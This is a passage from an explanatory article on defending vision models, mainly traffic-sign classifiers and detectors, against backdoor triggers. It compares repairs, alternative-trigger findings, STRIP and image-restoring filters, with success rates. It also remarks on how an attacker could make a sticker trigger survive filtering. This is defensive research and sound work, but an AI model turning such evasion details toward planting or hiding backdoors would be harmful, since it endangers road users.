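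The 3.7% makes the repair look better than it is, however, because two of the three attacks in the test rename signs and only one hides them. The recommended repair left a median ASR of 1.4% for renaming but 25.1% for disappearance, so about one triggered sign in four still went missing. The simpler version left 2.0% for renaming and 10.0% for disappearance, and it barely reduced clean performance.

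Dunnett and colleagues prefer the more elaborate version because they consider it more reliable when the owner doesn't know which kind of attack to expect, and more stable when clean images are scarce. With only 25 images, its median ASR on signs was 10.8%, compared with 43.3% for a loss-raising version that also picked confident signs. Judging by these sign results, though, an owner with 100 clean road scenes would probably do better with the simpler repair.

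Almost no level of pruning was useful on detectors. The ASR fell below 50% only after the team pruned more than half of the channels, and by then the detector was also failing on clean scenes. Against disappearance attacks, pruning raised the ASR, since a damaged detector misses more signs whether or not they carry a trigger.

The published timings imply that the adversarial repair takes about 13 to 32 minutes for 100 images on one Nvidia H100, depending on the detector. Choosing its settings is a bigger obstacle than the running time. Pixel changes much smaller or larger than 8 worked less well on FCOS and YOLOv5, and DINO needed patterns computed on the partly repaired model, while the other two needed patterns computed on the original. The team chose these settings by looking at the attack success rate, which the owner of an unfamiliar detector can't measure.

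This is the only repair described here that its developers tested on real signs with real triggers. They ran the repaired detectors, including those repaired by fine-tuning and pruning, on PTSD, the photographs with blue notes. The paper charts the results but doesn't give the numbers. According to its text, real and drawn triggers generally gave close results, and the real ones were at least as effective at causing misclassification. The median TDR was similar, but the worst cases were worse with real triggers, which the team attributes to light, viewing angle and print quality. Tests with drawn squares therefore seem to predict a repair's typical result fairly well, but its worst results less well.

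### When one trigger is gone

All these repairs are considered successful if the original trigger stops working. In their 2026 paper on alternative triggers, Abad and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test, because many different patterns can produce the same internal representation in the network.

To find such patterns, they first computed the direction $d$ in which the trigger shifts the network's internal features, much as Karayalçin and colleagues did. Then they searched for a small change to each image that maximises

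$$-L(F(x), t) + \beta \, \langle \varphi(x), d \rangle$$

where $L$ is the loss for the target class $t$, $\varphi(x)$ is the list of internal features and $\beta$ sets the importance of the second term. The first part pushes the image towards the attacker's class. The second rewards it for getting there along the direction the trigger uses.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with tests before and after repairs. On CIFAR-10, Neural Attention Distillation reduced the original triggers' success rate to 7–10%, about the level of chance with ten classes, but the alternative patterns still worked on 63–85% of images. After BAN, a newer repair that trains the network while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers worked on 8–21% of images and the alternatives on 74–87%.

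The team fine-tuned backdoored models on triggered images with their correct labels, as an owner might after recovering a yellow square by trigger inversion. For most attacks, this disabled the original trigger, but alternative patterns often kept working. Fine-tuning on the alternative patterns instead also mostly failed. On CIFAR-10, more than 95% of those patterns still worked afterwards for three of the four kinds of backdoor.

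It is less certain that the surviving weakness is the backdoor. The search could change each pixel by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, and adversarial patterns of that size often fool networks that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues recognise that an ordinary adversarial pattern can reach the target class without using the backdoor, and they added the second term, which rewards movement along $d$, to rule that out. But a search that rewards such movement will tend to produce it, so the alignment isn't independent evidence that the backdoor survived. The most useful comparison would be the same search, with the same limit, on clean networks that had gone through the same repairs.

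The program also computes a new pattern for every image and spreads it over the whole picture, so no one could reproduce these patterns with stickers or tape. None of the tests used road signs. The finding matters more for how owners check a repair. If a sign classifier now ignores a yellow square of one size, owners should also test it with other sizes, shades and shapes, and run trigger inversion again. The detector repair of Dunnett and colleagues needs the same check, since they measured it with the triggers used in training.

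### Testing each picture on the road

A user who can send images to a model but can't change it has to filter the images. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, relies on a good trigger overriding everything else in the picture. The program blends the camera's crop with many other sign photographs, one at a time, and runs each blend through the network. A normal stop sign blended with a yield sign, a 50 km/h sign and so on should produce varied, low-confidence predictions. If a trigger is present and survives the blending, the network will keep predicting the attacker's chosen label, such as "110 km/h", with high confidence.

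The program measures this with entropy, as the decoy method does. A blend that the network rates as 50% "stop" and 50% "yield" has an entropy of 0.69, while one it rates as 99% "110 km/h" has an entropy of about 0.06. The program rejects the picture if the average entropy over all the blends is below a threshold set on clean signs.

STRIP doesn't depend on how the attacker labelled the training data, so clean-label poisoning doesn't directly help a backdoor evade it. A backdoor that acts on only one kind of sign might evade it, because blending a stop sign with other signs also weakens the features that make it a stop sign. A small sticker seen from far away may also fade in the blend. With 50 blends, the classifier has to run 51 times for every sign. STRIP was also among the defences that failed on the face photographs used by Wenger and colleagues.

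Other filters are meant to destroy the trigger while preserving the sign. Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, compared ten ways of altering an image and found that shrinking and re-enlarging it damaged triggers the most. Their program first gets a label from the network, then shrinks the image by a random factor, which merges neighbouring pixels. A separate network, trained on ordinary photographs, enlarges the image and fills in plausible detail. Because this second network was not trained on the trigger, it is unlikely to restore it.

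If the label changes, the program uses the new label, on the assumption that a trigger has been removed. If it doesn't change, the program removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad gradients to fine texture, and checks the label again after each removal. This second stage targets triggers such as faint stripes. If no step changes the label, the program treats the picture as clean.

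On CIFAR-10, this defence cut the ASR of a 6 by 6 patch from 100% to 2.4%, but it was much weaker on GTSRB. The table gives percentages for the patch attack and includes two versions of Lite-BD that use different enlarging networks. SampDetox is an older filter that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

| Filter on GTSRB | Clean accuracy | Triggered signs read correctly | ASR | Seconds per image |
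|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | – | 93.7 | – |
| Lite-BD, Real-ESRGAN | 91.2 | 43.6 | 54.4 | 0.07 |
| Lite-BD, SwinIR | 95.1 | 51.9 | 46.5 | 0.07 |
| SampDetox | 89.2 | 80.9 | 24.2 | 4.25 |

About half the triggered signs still got the attacker's label. Miah and Bi don't explain why signs were so much harder than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. They used a different network for GTSRB, VGG-11 instead of ResNet-18, so the images or the network could be the reason. Over all ten attacks, the Real-ESRGAN version reduced the average attack success rate on GTSRB to 20.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 82.6%, which is a large loss when almost none of the signs a car meets will have a trigger.

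SampDetox did better against the patch, but its diffusion model had been trained on GTSRB itself. It is also slow, since a car at 50 km/h travels 59 metres in the 4.25 seconds it takes to run. Delay is a bigger problem for object detectors. According to Dunnett and colleagues, one run-time test for them needs two searches, one for objects the detector has been made to mislabel and one for objects it has been made to miss, and each search runs the detector several times per image.

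Miah and Bi tested only drawn triggers, and a real sticker would probably be harder to filter out. A filter that shrinks and restores the picture degrades the sign much as distance does. To make a sticker work from both 5 and 30 metres, an attacker has to train the backdoor on triggers of many sizes and degrees of sharpness, which should also help it survive the filter.
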